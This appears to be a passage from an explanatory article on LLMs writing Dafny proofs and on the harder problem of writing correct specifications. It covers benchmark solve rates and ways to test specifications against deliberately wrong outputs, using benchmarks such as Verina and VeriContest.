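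LLMs are quickly reducing the work of writing proofs. Bursuc and colleagues looked at an older Dafny benchmark that supplies the program and specification, so the model only has to complete the proof. They found that the best model solved 68% of the tasks in June 2024 and 89% a little over a year later. Together, the tested models solved 96%. An evolutionary search can also save effort by running quick tests first and attempting proofs only for the programs that pass.

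Writing the right specification is harder to automate, because it depends on what people want. Livshits doubts that formal methods fit the way many people use AI to write code. Developers have to confirm specifications and resolve unclear cases unless the whole process is automatic, and those used to accepting every change may approve a specification without reading it. Livshits prefers to build simple safety rules into code generation, such as always inserting a check before an array access.

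Users can test a specification before they start a search by giving it wrong outputs that it should reject. For sorting, the first postcondition in the table fails this test because it accepts an empty output for the input [3, 1, 2]. Ye and colleagues altered each correct example in Verina to make at least three wrong ones, or one where the answer was true or false. VeriContest includes a tool that turns a postcondition into ordinary code that can run on both right and wrong outputs. A specification that passes these tests may still accept a wrong output that nobody thought to include. But the median specification in Verina is four lines long, so a person can also read it closely before using it to evaluate thousands of candidates.
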